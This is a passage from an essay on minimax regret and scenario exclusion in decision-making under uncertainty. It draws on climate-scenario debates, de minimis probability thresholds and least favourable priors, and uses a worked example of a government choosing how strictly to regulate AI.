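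Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the scenario's, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for projected emissions up to 2050 under current and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were heading below the scenario's.

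The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schwalm and his colleagues were mainly interested in the period up to 2050, and they used cumulative emissions, which respond slowly to changes in the energy system. Hausfather and Peters were more concerned with where that system would be by 2100. A scenario can be a fair guide to the next thirty years and far-fetched for the end of the century, so a panel that calls a scenario plausible should also say up to what date. For 2100, I find the coal argument against RCP8.5 more persuasive than the scenario's match with past emissions, because the coal argument concerns what would have to happen between now and then.

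Moderate emissions could still produce severe warming if the climate proved unusually sensitive. Cai cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the surface by 3°C, with a 66 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 2.5 and 4°C. A panel that drops RCP8.5 therefore has to keep cases that combine moderate emissions with high sensitivity if it wants to cover severe warming.

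In 2025, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues circulated a scenario design for CMIP7, the newest round of coordinated climate-model experiments, that lowered the top of the emissions range. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new "High" scenario has the highest emissions they still consider plausible, and allows for governments abandoning existing climate policies. They gave reasons for the new upper limit but did not estimate the probability of reaching it.

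### Publication as the screen

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built their scenarios entirely from published models. They combined five accounts of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of economic damage from warming. This gave 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 combinations, each of which served as a scenario. The analysis had three steps:

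1. For each combination, find the path of emission cuts that gives the highest expected welfare. This produces 100 candidate policies.
2. Test every policy in every combination, which gives 10,000 results.
3. Apply minimax regret to the results, using the policy designed for each combination as the best available there.

Rennels and colleagues used probabilities for uncertain quantities within each combination, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions, but not for the combinations themselves.

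The winning policy reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, earlier than about 80 per cent of the candidates. Its expected peak warming is between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the combination, whereas across all the candidates it can reach 5°C. The policy is strict because cutting too little can cause far more regret than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting that much less. When Rennels and colleagues compared the largest regrets instead of the averages, the ratio was about fifteen. The highest regrets come from combinations in which warming keeps slowing economic growth, especially when emissions are also high.

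Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest average welfare when all 100 combinations are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to regret aversion. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights, minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare, an equivalence that Anderson and Zachary state in terms of costs, so these two policies should have been the same. They probably differ because Rennels and colleagues chose the policy with the lowest average regret from the 100 candidates, but calculated the one with the highest average welfare without restricting it to that list. The list of options can therefore produce a thirty-year gap with no change in the attitude to regret, and it may also partly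 explain why the winning policy reaches zero so early.

Outsiders can check a publication screen. If every component needs a published source, an analyst cannot quietly add a convenient scenario or drop an awkward one. But many published models are missing from the 100 combinations, partly because Rennels and colleagues needed components that fitted together with little alteration. Cai describes a damage function, published by the economist Martin Weitzman, under which the world loses half its output at 6°C of warming. He also reports a study in which five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, raised the initial estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. Neither is among the five damage models, and including them might lead minimax regret to recommend still faster emissions cuts.

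Rennels and colleagues also had to override the results of one of the models they included. In the 2015 damage function by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, cold countries can benefit from warming, and over several centuries the benefits to Mongolia, Iceland and Finland grow to thousands of times what their economies would be without warming. Rennels and colleagues considered this unreasonable and capped the gain at 500 per cent; an earlier group had capped it at 100 per cent. Both caps are plausibility cutoffs, which the analysts chose after including the model because it had been published.

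A publication screen is also slow to remove a scenario that experts no longer believe. SSP5, one of the five accounts of growth and emissions, describes a future of heavy fossil-fuel use, and its path without climate policy is the basis for SSP5-8.5. The screen keeps that path in the set, although the designers of CMIP7 have judged its emissions implausible. Repeating the analysis without SSP5 would show whether the winning policy still reaches zero emissions in 2050.

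### Why numbers replaced only one of these screens

| Screen | Main ground for including a scenario | Did numbers replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum credible accident | A recognised way for an accident to start | Largely, through accident frequencies |
| Future Energy Scenarios | Relevance to policy goals | No, but planners tested the extreme cases |
| Climate emission scenarios | The range in the literature, later checked against trends | No, although some researchers asked for probabilities |
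| Rennels and colleagues | Publication, and fit with the other models | No, but the analysts capped extreme results |

Reactor engineers could replace expert screening with probability estimates because a reactor has thousands of parts that fail often enough to count. Fault trees combine those counts into an estimate for an accident that has never happened. The estimate can be badly wrong, as early ones were, but engineers can improve it when, for example, a pump fails more often than expected. A national energy transition has few parts with such a record. Planners can measure how quickly the cost of solar panels falls, but there have not been enough national attempts to reach net zero to estimate how often such attempts fail.

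Scenario C, fast and harmful AI progress, is more like an energy transition than a reactor. The government's analysts might find failure rates for particular safeguards, but they could not combine them into a probability for C unless they also knew the main ways harm could happen. General Electric's staff had the same difficulty in 1953 with a machine they had been operating for years.

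## Whether excluding a scenario is a probability judgment

When the American nuclear regulator left its worst category of accident out of environmental statements, it gave a probability as the reason. Most panels give no number. They call a scenario incredible, or leave it off the list without comment. Critics of minimax regret think that these panels also rely on a probability, and their argument has four steps:

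1. Leaving a scenario out means giving it no weight, however large the regrets in it.
2. The only good reason to do that is a belief that the scenario is improbable enough to ignore.
3. That belief is a subjective probability.
4. So an analyst who can draw the line already has the probabilities that the method was supposed to do without.

The claim that an excluded scenario has no weight is correct for the exclusions people argue about. Once the government's analysts drop scenario C, fast and harmful AI progress, minimax regret selects light rules, and it would still select them if their payoff in C were −60,000 instead of −60. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who excludes a state will not take any bet on it. Suppose the government could add an emergency shutdown system to light rules at a cost of 0.01 units, and the system would reduce the loss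 in C from 60 to 10. With C excluded, the system has a regret of 0.01 in scenarios A and B and no benefit in either, so minimax regret rejects it.

### Other reasons for leaving a scenario out

Analysts can drop a scenario for reasons other than improbability. In 2015, National Grid could have dropped 17 of its 19 scenarios and recommended the same capacity, without anyone judging the 17 improbable. Analysts also drop scenarios that contradict themselves, such as a future in which AI progress stops for a decade but AI systems improve every year during that decade. Critics can accept both reasons, because dropping an irrelevant scenario doesn't change the result and everyone gives a contradictory one a probability of zero. Neither reason applies to C, which is consistent and determines the choice.

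Excluding a scenario for lack of evidence is a harder case for the critics. A panel might admit only scenarios supported by some scientific argument, which would exclude scenario D, in which heavy rules awaken a sleeping machine. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes the related suggestion that evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes determinate probabilities, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero.

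A critic can reply that the panel's requirement depends on a belief that scenarios without a scientific argument behind them seldom happen. If a third of past disasters had come from such scenarios, a sensible panel would start admitting them, just as Semmelweis's colleagues should have accepted the death rates before anyone could explain them. Rounding down also depends on a belief about probability, because the analyst must first judge that the outcome is very improbable. Nobody has a determinate probability for C either, and that is no reason to treat its probability as zero.

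The reply shows that the panel needs a belief about the excluded scenarios as a class. This is less than the critics want to prove, because the panel may have no opinion about the probability of any particular scenario.

### How much an analyst must know to exclude something

An analyst who drops C because its probability is below 1 per cent does not need to know whether it is 0.9 per cent or one in a trillion, or how the remaining probability divides between A and B. The analyst may even judge only that C is less likely than some benchmark, without assigning any numbers. Whether such a weak belief counts as a subjective probability depends partly on how the term is defined, but it is still a judgment about how likely C is.

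Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that a measure of how many probability distributions favour an option need not itself be a probability, because the distributions need not be rival candidates of which exactly one is correct. They find this argument much harder to apply to futures, since exactly one future will happen. An analyst who decides which scenarios are worth considering faces the same difficulty.

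The argument's final step is its weakest. A doctor can be sure that a cough is not plague without knowing the odds of a cold or an allergy. Similarly, analysts can rule out the sleeping machine without learning anything about the relative chances of A, B and C. They still can't calculate an expected result, so they still have a reason to use a rule that doesn't require one.

Critics have a better reply, which is that a cutoff gives full effect to every scenario that passes and none to those that fail. With a threshold of 1 per cent, C leads to the choice of heavy rules if its probability is 1.1 per cent but has no influence at 0.9 per cent. Yet even at 1.1 per cent, light rules have the lowest average regret, about 0.6, compared with 3.1 for staged rules and at least 7.9 for heavy ones.

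How damaging this is depends on what the analysts know. If they can say only that C is not negligible, its probability might be 2 per cent or 60 per cent, and giving it full effect is a reasonable form of caution. But if they are debating whether C falls just above or just below the cutoff, they already believe its probability is close to 1 per cent, and admitting C and then applying minimax regret ignores that belief.

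They could instead keep C on the list and cap its probability at 1 per cent. Light rules would still win in the worked example, but the size of the harm would matter again. If the regret of light rules in C were 5,500 instead of 55, their largest expected regret would be 55 and they would lose. An analyst who excludes C would choose light rules in both cases.

### The partition problem

A probability threshold also makes the result depend on how finely the analysts divide the future. Suppose they give scenario A a probability of 60 per cent, B 36 per cent and C 4 per cent, and drop any scenario below 1 per cent.

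| Scenarios on the analysts' list | Scenarios that pass | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | All three | Heavy rules |
| A, B and five versions of C at 0.8% each | A and B | Light rules |
| A, B, one version of C at 1.2% and four at 0.7% each | A, B and the 1.2% version | Heavy rules |
| 125 versions of A, B and C at 0.8% each | None | No choice possible |

The five versions of C might differ only in which company has the accident. The danger and the analysts' knowledge of it are the same in the first three rows, but the choice switches from heavy rules to light ones and back. Minimax regret makes the switch abrupt. In a weighted average, a version with a probability of 1.2 per cent would have less than a third of C's weight, but in a minimax-regret analysis it has the same effect as all of C. Splitting C makes no difference until the last version falls below the threshold,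 and then the danger drops out of the analysis completely.

Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes the same problem for a homeowner who wants to hang a painting. One house in 10,000 in the area has asbestos in its walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. With a threshold of one in 15,000, the owner must take the risk of asbestos seriously but may ignore the separate risks of blue and brown asbestos, which are one in 20,000 each. Smith adds that if the owner also distinguished the exact quantities of plaster, wood and concrete that might come out of the wall, every possible outcome would fall below the threshold, leaving nothing to evaluate.

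This can happen even in a game that anyone would want to play. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays the player a whole number of dollars, drawn at random from −1 up to some large N. If N is 199, the player gains $99 on average and can lose at most $1. But each of the 201 outcomes has a probability of just under half a per cent, so a player who ignored every outcome with a probability below 1 per cent would ignore the entire game.

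The philosopher Henry Kyburg found the same difficulty in ordinary belief in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. If that justifies believing that a ticket will lose, a person may believe this of every ticket while knowing that one of them will win. Kyburg's solution was to deny that being justified in believing each of several claims justifies believing that they are all true. A panel that excludes scenarios one at a time can't use this solution, because its final list leaves them all out together.

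Thresholds also give conflicting answers across populations. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that whether a risk is small enough to ignore must depend on how many people bear it. Suppose regulators may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death from a chemical in a town of 10,000 people. If 1,000 such towns use the same chemical, each town may ignore the risk, although someone among the 10 million residents will almost certainly die from it. The regulators could apply the threshold to the whole population over time, but they would have to foresee what other risks people will face, including those from chemicals that nobody has introduced yet. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no ordinary decision-maker could do this, and conclude that such thresholds have no place in rational choice.

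### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers want a threshold to avoid what they see as absurd results of maximizing expected value. Smith gives the example of a stranger who demands someone's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions. If the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, refusing leads to several deaths on average, so an expected-value maximizer should hand over the wallet. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. His own threshold is about one in a quadrillion, the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.

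People who maximize expected value can follow Lundgren and Stefánsson's advice and use no threshold if they accept a few strange results, but people who use minimax regret cannot. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 units to the sleeping machine lowers expected value by a ten-millionth of a unit, while a minimax-regret analysis counts it as a regret of 100.

Any threshold can also produce odd choices between options that differ only in an excluded scenario. In Lundgren and Stefánsson's example, a committee choosing paint for a playground considers two that are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee excludes the scenario in which such a child visits the playground, the paints count as equally good, although the carcinogenic one is never better and is sometimes worse. Replying to a later version of this objection in *In Defence of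 Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith says one can accept the result, because anyone entitled to ignore the scenario is entitled to treat the paints as equal, or break ties by expected utility with every scenario included.

A minimax-regret analyst could break ties by putting the excluded scenarios back without giving them probabilities, but this only works for exact ties. If the dangerous paint were a penny cheaper, there would be no tie to break and the analyst would choose it.

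*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) raises a different problem. People who treat small probabilities as zero violate a principle called Independence, and a trader can exploit them. Suppose someone with a threshold of 1 per cent prefers a 1.5 per cent chance of £1 million to a certain £10. If a coin toss first decides whether they get anything at all, the chance of the million falls to 0.75 per cent, so they ignore it and prefer an even chance of £10. A trader can charge them a penny before the toss to swap their chance of the million for the £10 and, if they win the toss, another penny to swap back. Either way, they end up worse off than if they had never traded.

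A government could change its mind in a similar way. If fast AI progress has a 16 per cent chance, and harm has a 5 per cent chance once progress is fast, the probability of C is 0.8 per cent. The analysts drop C and choose light rules. If progress then proves fast, the probability of C rises to 5 per cent, so the analysts restore it and choose heavy rules. They could have predicted this change, and the government may have to pay to dismantle rules it has just introduced.

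### Repairs to the threshold

Analysts can prevent arbitrary splitting by dividing the future only as finely as the decision requires. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply in which researchers started from a performance target, meeting demand in 95 per cent of years. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This gave them two scenarios, "too dry" and "wet enough". In the AI example, the analysts could group together every future in which light rules have a regret above 50. All five versions of C would fall into that group, whose 4 per cent probability is well above the threshold.

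Helgeson notes that a coarse grouping puts very different outcomes in the same scenario, so no single payoff describes them all. The Boston division also suits the policy it started from and may be a poor way to judge others. Grouping outcomes by exact value avoids mixing good and bad ones, but *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* objects that this may still divide the future too finely, since every passing second could add a little value to the world. A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests merging neighbouring outcomes until their joint probability is large enough to consider, though someone still has to decide how wide a neighbourhood can be.

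Another repair, which Smith takes from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, is to compare each scenario's probability with those of the others instead of with a fixed number. The analysts might drop any scenario less than a fortieth as likely as the most likely one. At least one scenario always passes this test, which solves the problem in the last row of the table, but the problems in the other rows remain. With A at 60 per cent, the cutoff is 1.5 per cent, so the analysts keep C if they treat it as one scenario but drop it if they split it into five. If they split A and B as finely as C, all 125 versions are equally likely and they exclude nothing.

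The analysts could also limit the total probability of everything they leave out. If that total is capped at 1 per cent, they can drop one of the five versions of C but not two, and heavy rules still win. Tail discounting, a similar idea, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, when their combined probability is tiny. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* argues that this would probably not exclude human extinction, even if extinction were very improbable, as long as still worse outcomes were likely enough. Extreme scenarios are less protected from exclusion under minimax regret. If the analysts trim each option's regrets, they first drop the scenario where its regret is largest, because that scenario is always at the end of the ranking. Limits on the total solve the partition problem, but they require the analysts to add up probabilities and so concede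 the critics' point.

Smith's own repair does not use probabilities to choose what to ignore. He proposes to exclude outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation if they occurred. A fatal crash on a short drive to the pharmacy would need such an explanation, such as failed brakes. A death in a lottery would not. If an executioner draws one ticket from a barrel and kills an innocent person if the ticket is marked, drawing the marked ticket needs no special explanation, however many blank tickets the barrel holds. Smith concludes that a driver may ignore the crash but nobody may ignore the death in the lottery, even if it is less probable than the crash.

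As in a possibility measure, "X or Y" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of X and Y. If C is too normal to ignore, at least one of its five versions is too. When all five have the same regrets, keeping that one preserves the minimax-regret choice. When they differ in severity, splitting C can still exclude the worst of them, though Smith proves that, under his own decision rule, further splitting eventually stops making a difference.

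Whether an event is abnormal depends on the evidence, and low frequency alone doesn't make it so. According to Smith, a high radon reading isn't abnormal just because building materials release little radon on average. If the materials had passed a thorough radioactivity test, a high reading would need explaining. By the same reasoning, the government's analysts could not exclude C merely because serious AI accidents had been rare. They would need something more like a test result that C's occurrence would contradict.

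Smith's example of a damaged building shows a problem with this approach. The roof rests on 20 supports and collapses if any one of them fails. Each support has passed careful checks, so each failure would be abnormal, and therefore a collapse would be too. But if each support had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the roof would have an 18 per cent chance of collapsing. Smith leaves this problem open. Abnormality is a counterexample to the claim that every exclusion starts from a probability, but relying on it to decide that the building is safe to move into would be a serious mistake.

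### Realistic threats and plausible mechanisms

Precautionary principles also need a cutoff. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, describes them as applying when an activity can lead to a catastrophe, and one can imagine a way for almost any activity to do so. Gardiner's 2006 version is limited to "realistic" outcomes whose likelihoods are largely unknown. Gardiner also takes two conditions about value from John Rawls: some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

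Gardiner's conditions about value limit the damage from admitting a scenario by mistake. In the worked example, heavy rules guarantee at least −5, while light rules could bring 12. A government that cares about the difference would not meet his conditions, so it could not use his principle to justify heavy rules. Minimax regret counts those lost gains as regret, but it includes no condition under which a government should stop using it. Gardiner's test of realism can therefore be looser than a minimax-regret analyst's.

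The philosopher Daniel Steel makes the test more specific in his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He looks for a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could cause harm. He also requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it is supposed to justify. In the AI example, if analysts counted disasters with no plausible mechanism against light rules, they would also have to count the sleeping machine against heavy ones. The consistency requirement prevents a panel from building a one-sided list, and nobody has to estimate a probability.

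Splitting a scenario also need not make it fail a mechanism test. If there is a plausible mechanism by which fast AI progress could cause great harm, dividing C by company or by year leaves versions that can each rely on it. This is a better defence of a qualitative cutoff than the claim that "realistic" has nothing to do with likelihood. The test's weakness is that it admits a mechanism whether it operates one time in ten or one time in a billion. An analyst who used it with minimax regret would have a long list of scenarios, including some very remote dangers that were not discounted for being unlikely. Trimming that list would probably require judging how often each mechanism operates.

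### The version of the charge that survives

Analysts can exclude a scenario without having a probability for every scenario, and an exclusion need not begin with a probability at all, contrary to what critics say. Analysts can exclude scenarios because they are irrelevant, contradictory, abnormal or without a mechanism. But when an exclusion changes the choice, the analysts have to defend acting on the result, which requires believing that the excluded scenarios are improbable *taken together*. If they split C into five versions and dropped them all, they could not defend light rules by saying that each version was below 1 per cent, because they would still believe that C had a 4 per cent chance.

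That belief is a subjective probability judgment, although it can be as vague as "unlikely enough to accept the risk". It is harder to justify than a judgment about any one scenario because it also covers futures that nobody on the panel thought of.

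## The probabilities implied by a minimax-regret choice

Critics also argue that, even when everyone accepts the list of scenarios, analysts who follow minimax regret act on probabilities they may never write down. Their reason is that the option with the smallest maximum regret is also the one that somebody with particular probabilities would choose by maximizing expected value. A theorem from game theory supports the critics in some decisions but not in others.

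### The minimax theorem

Minimax regret can be described as a game in which the government picks an option, an opponent picks a scenario, and the government pays the opponent an amount equal to its regret. If both can randomize, the government chooses a mix of options and the opponent chooses a probability distribution over the scenarios. The opponent's best distribution maximizes the smallest expected regret the government can achieve. Statisticians call this distribution the least favourable prior.

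According to the minimax theorem, that amount equals the largest expected regret of the government's best mix. Someone who believed the least favourable prior and wanted the lowest expected regret therefore could not improve on the mix. The mix would also give them the highest expected payoff, since the option with the lowest expected regret under a given prior also has the highest expected payoff. The finite version of the theorem in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) also guarantees that a least favourable prior exists.

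The government must be able to mix its options, either by lottery or by scaling a policy up or down. Anderson and Zachary cite a result by Shapiro and Kleywegt that covers scaling when the list of scenarios is finite. It requires that any blend of two available options also be available, and that the blend's regret in each scenario be no higher than the weighted average of the two options' regrets.

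AI rules might not meet the second condition. A government could apply staged rules to some companies and heavy rules to the rest, and in scenarios A and B the result might be an average of the two policies' results. But if one company under staged rules could cause all the harm in C, the mix would do as badly there as staged rules for everyone. Choosing a policy by lottery would meet the conditions, but most governments would be reluctant to explain that to the public.

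Some choices are easy to scale. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) consider a person who must state the probability of an event that starts at even odds. The person receives one signal that the event will happen, from a source that might be useless, perfect or anything in between. Regret is the squared distance from the answer of someone who knew the quality of the source. The minimax-regret answer is 3/4, halfway between the right answer for a useless source (1/2) and for a perfect one (1). The person can give this answer without randomizing. Someone who thought the source was equally likely to be useless or perfect would give the same answer.

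### Deriving the probability of scenario C

Suppose the government can mix its options, C (fast and harmful progress) has probability p, and B (fast and benign progress) has probability 1 − p. The expected regrets are 55p for light rules, 3 + 12p for staged rules and 9 − 9p for heavy rules.

| Probability of C | Light | Staged | Heavy | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 3.6 | 8.55 | 2.75 |
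| 20% | 11 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 2/7 (29%) | 15.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 55 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent wants the last column to be as high as possible. It peaks where staged and heavy rules tie:

3 + 12p = 9 − 9p, so p = 2/7.

The expected regret there is 45/7, or about 6.4. Moving probability from B to A (slow progress) would let the government lower its expected regret, because heavy rules have a regret of 8 in A and 9 in B. The least favourable prior therefore assigns a probability of 0 to A, 5/7 to B and 2/7 to C.

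Suppose the government mixes staged and heavy rules, and let t be the share of staged rules. The mix's regret is 9 − 6t in B and 15t in C. These are equal when t is 3/7, so the best mix is 3/7 staged and 4/7 heavy. Its regret is 45/7 in both scenarios and lower in A. Including light rules can't improve on this, because 45/7 is the lowest expected regret any mix can achieve against the least favourable prior.

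A person who held that prior would be equally happy with this mix, staged rules alone, heavy rules alone or any other mix of the two. The proportions come from equalizing the regrets. For example, adding the subsidy for faster AI development as an option, with payoffs of 20 in B and −100 in C, raises the share of staged rules from 3/7 to 17/21 but leaves the implied probability of C at 2/7.

If the government cannot mix, it chooses heavy rules. An expected-value maximizer would do the same if it gave C any probability above 2/7 and B the rest, so the choice is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

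### When a limit on C becomes its probability

Suppose the analysts limit the probability of C to c and use the scenario measure, which compares each option with the best one in each scenario. The opponent must then choose a distribution within this limit. The smallest achievable regret rises with the probability of C until that probability reaches 2/7, so if c is below 2/7, the opponent gives C a probability of exactly c and B the rest.

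For c between 3/43 (about 7 per cent) and 2/7, the best reply is staged rules. An expected-value maximizer who assigned a probability of exactly c to C and 1 − c to B would also choose staged rules. A government that says "at most 20 per cent" therefore acts like one that says "20 per cent", although the first statement is much weaker. Below 3/43, both choose light rules. Above 2/7, the limit no longer affects the choice, and the government returns to the mix of 3/7 and 4/7.

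Statisticians call this approach gamma-minimax. They allow a family of distributions and choose against the least favourable one. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) uses it to remove noise from signals. The paper fixes the probability that an unknown quantity is zero and otherwise allows any symmetric distribution between −m and m. When m is small enough, the least favourable distribution puts all the remaining probability at the two ends. Here too the worst case lies at the limits the analyst set, so those limits largely determine the answer.

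In the worked example, the limit matches the probability only if mixing is allowed. Without mixing, staged rules remain the minimax-regret choice until the limit reaches 50 per cent, whereas someone who gave C a probability of exactly 40 per cent would choose heavy rules.

The match also depends on how the analysts measure regret. The distribution measure compares the government with one that knew only the probabilities. Under this measure, the minimax-regret choice for a limit c between 3/43 and 25 per cent is a mix of light and staged rules in which the share of light rules is 3/(43c). The mix is about 70 per cent light with a limit of 10 per cent and about 35 per cent light with a limit of 20 per cent. An expected-value maximizer would accept such a mix only if light and staged rules tied, which happens when C has a probability of exactly 3/43, or about 7 per cent. The implied probability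 is therefore the same whether the limit is 10 or 20 per cent. Critics are right that the limit can serve as a probability, but only under the scenario measure.

### Good's test

Hansen and Sargent recommend I. J. Good's test, which is to accept a minimax choice only if its least favourable distribution is reasonable (*Rational Decisions*, 1952, reprinted 1992). In the worked example, the government would ask whether it is reasonable to assign a 29 per cent chance to C, a 71 per cent chance to B and no chance to A.

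Hardly anyone would say that slow progress is impossible, so the mix fails if the government applies the test strictly. The British capacity case fails more clearly. Capacity is continuous, so the theorem applies, and the least favourable prior gives all its weight to the two extreme scenarios that determined the answer. A planner who held this prior would have to believe that none of the five core scenarios could happen.

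A more lenient test is whether any reasonable distribution supports the choice. The mix of staged and heavy rules is also a best reply if C has a probability of about 27 per cent and A and B are equally likely. Similarly, a distribution with most of its weight on the core electricity scenarios, and enough on the severe one to balance them, might support 47.8 gigawatts. This test seems fairer, because the zeros in a least favourable prior show only which scenarios the opponent does not need.

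Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, apply a similar test after the data arrive. They update the least favourable prior on the data and ask whether a researcher could reasonably decide as if the posterior described the remaining uncertainty. They develop an example from the economist Jörg Stoye, in which 550 of 1,000 patients recover on an old treatment and 99 of 100 on a new one. When coin tosses assign patients to treatments, the minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by its number of recoveries minus half its number of patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule picks the old treatment, even though its recovery rate is 55 per cent and the new one's is 99 per cent.

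Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability one to the two recovery rates differing by one fixed amount, here about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. Data cannot change a probability of one, so the updated prior still puts the difference at 2.3 points. The example is extreme, because fair coin tosses would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in Lim and Park's simulated trials with 1,000 observations, the rule also quite often kept the old treatment when a standard significance test favoured the new one, especially when recovery rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent.

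In another example, a policymaker has studies of a policy from two other places. The policy's effect at home may differ by up to 2 units from its effect in the first study's setting, and by up to 1 from its effect in the second's. The first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second −0.05, each with a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule gives the first study no weight because its setting is less similar, and rejects the policy. Yet subtracting 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference in setting from the first study's estimate still leaves a benefit of 1.04.

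Whether the government concedes the charge by using Good's test depends on why it avoided probabilities. An official who thinks that a one-off event has no probability cannot call 29 per cent reasonable or unreasonable, and so cannot use the test. An official who can't settle on a number can still use it, because it only requires judging whether one distribution is reasonable, and 10 and 29 per cent might both seem so. But an official who rejects 29 per cent as too high has made a judgment about the probability of C, and could have stated it as an upper limit before doing the calculation. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic list Good's paper and a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins among the origins of gamma-minimax.

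### Choices that no distribution explains

If options cannot be mixed, a minimax-regret choice may not match any set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show this with three options and three scenarios. The figures are costs, which equal regrets here because in each scenario some option costs nothing.

| Cost | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
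| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret selects X. But the average cost of Y and Z is 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, which is less than the cost of X in each. So whatever the probabilities, at least one of Y and Z has a lower expected cost than X, and nobody minimizing expected cost would choose X.

This refutes the claim that every minimax-regret choice corresponds to some probabilities, but it doesn't show that X is a good choice. Under minimax regret too, a planner who could toss a coin between Y and Z would prefer doing so to choosing X, since the largest expected regret would be only 2.5. In defence of X, a planner who builds one power line cannot build the average of two, and X is the only option that rules out a regret of 5.

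Anderson and Zachary also prove a result that helps the critics. Suppose a rule combines an option's regrets into a single score that changes smoothly with the regrets and never improves when a regret rises. Suppose also that there are at least three options and that the rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that changing the costs of one option never alters how the rule ranks two others. Such a rule must amount to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

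The proof uses the fact that regret depends on the best available option. If a third option becomes cheaper in one scenario, the regrets of the other two can both rise by the same amount there. A rule with the independence property must keep the same ranking of those two options after every such shift, in any combination of scenarios. The rule can therefore depend only on a weighted sum of the regrets. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities.

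This result does not apply to minimax regret, which lacks the independence property. In the subsidy example, adding an option that nobody would choose changed the unmixed choice from heavy to staged rules. Minimax regret avoids fixed probabilities because it lets unchosen options affect the choice in this way. A defender who wants a smooth rule based on regret has to accept that influence or adopt probabilities.

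Minimax-regret choices between pairs of options can also form a cycle. Suppose that across three scenarios X costs 0, 1 and 3, Y costs 1, 3 and 0, and Z costs 3, 0 and 1. When only two are available, minimax regret picks Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. An expected-value maximizer could make all three choices only if the options had the same expected cost.

Critics take such results as evidence of incoherence. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, gives defenders a reply. He lists conditions on choice that together lead to minimax regret, including for sets of options that can be mixed by lottery. Anderson and Zachary count eight of these axioms and describe two that keep part of the independence property:

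- If every option gives the same result whichever scenario occurs, adding another cannot change the choice unless the new option is chosen.
- Adding an option cannot change the choice, unless the new option is chosen, if in each scenario some existing option is at least as good.

The subsidy can change the choice because it does better in B than any option already available. Adding an option that was never better than all the others would not change any existing regret. Stoye goes further and treats failures of independence as the sign that a person faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty the person does not reduce to probabilities. He sees the behaviour that critics call incoherent as a result of choosing without probabilities.

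Someone who accepts all eight of Stoye's axioms can follow minimax regret without confusion, but the axioms don't show that anyone should accept them. A public body that takes bids from competing firms has a practical reason not to. The axioms also don't help with the cutoff, because they apply to choices among options whose results in each scenario are already known.

### Acting as if and believing

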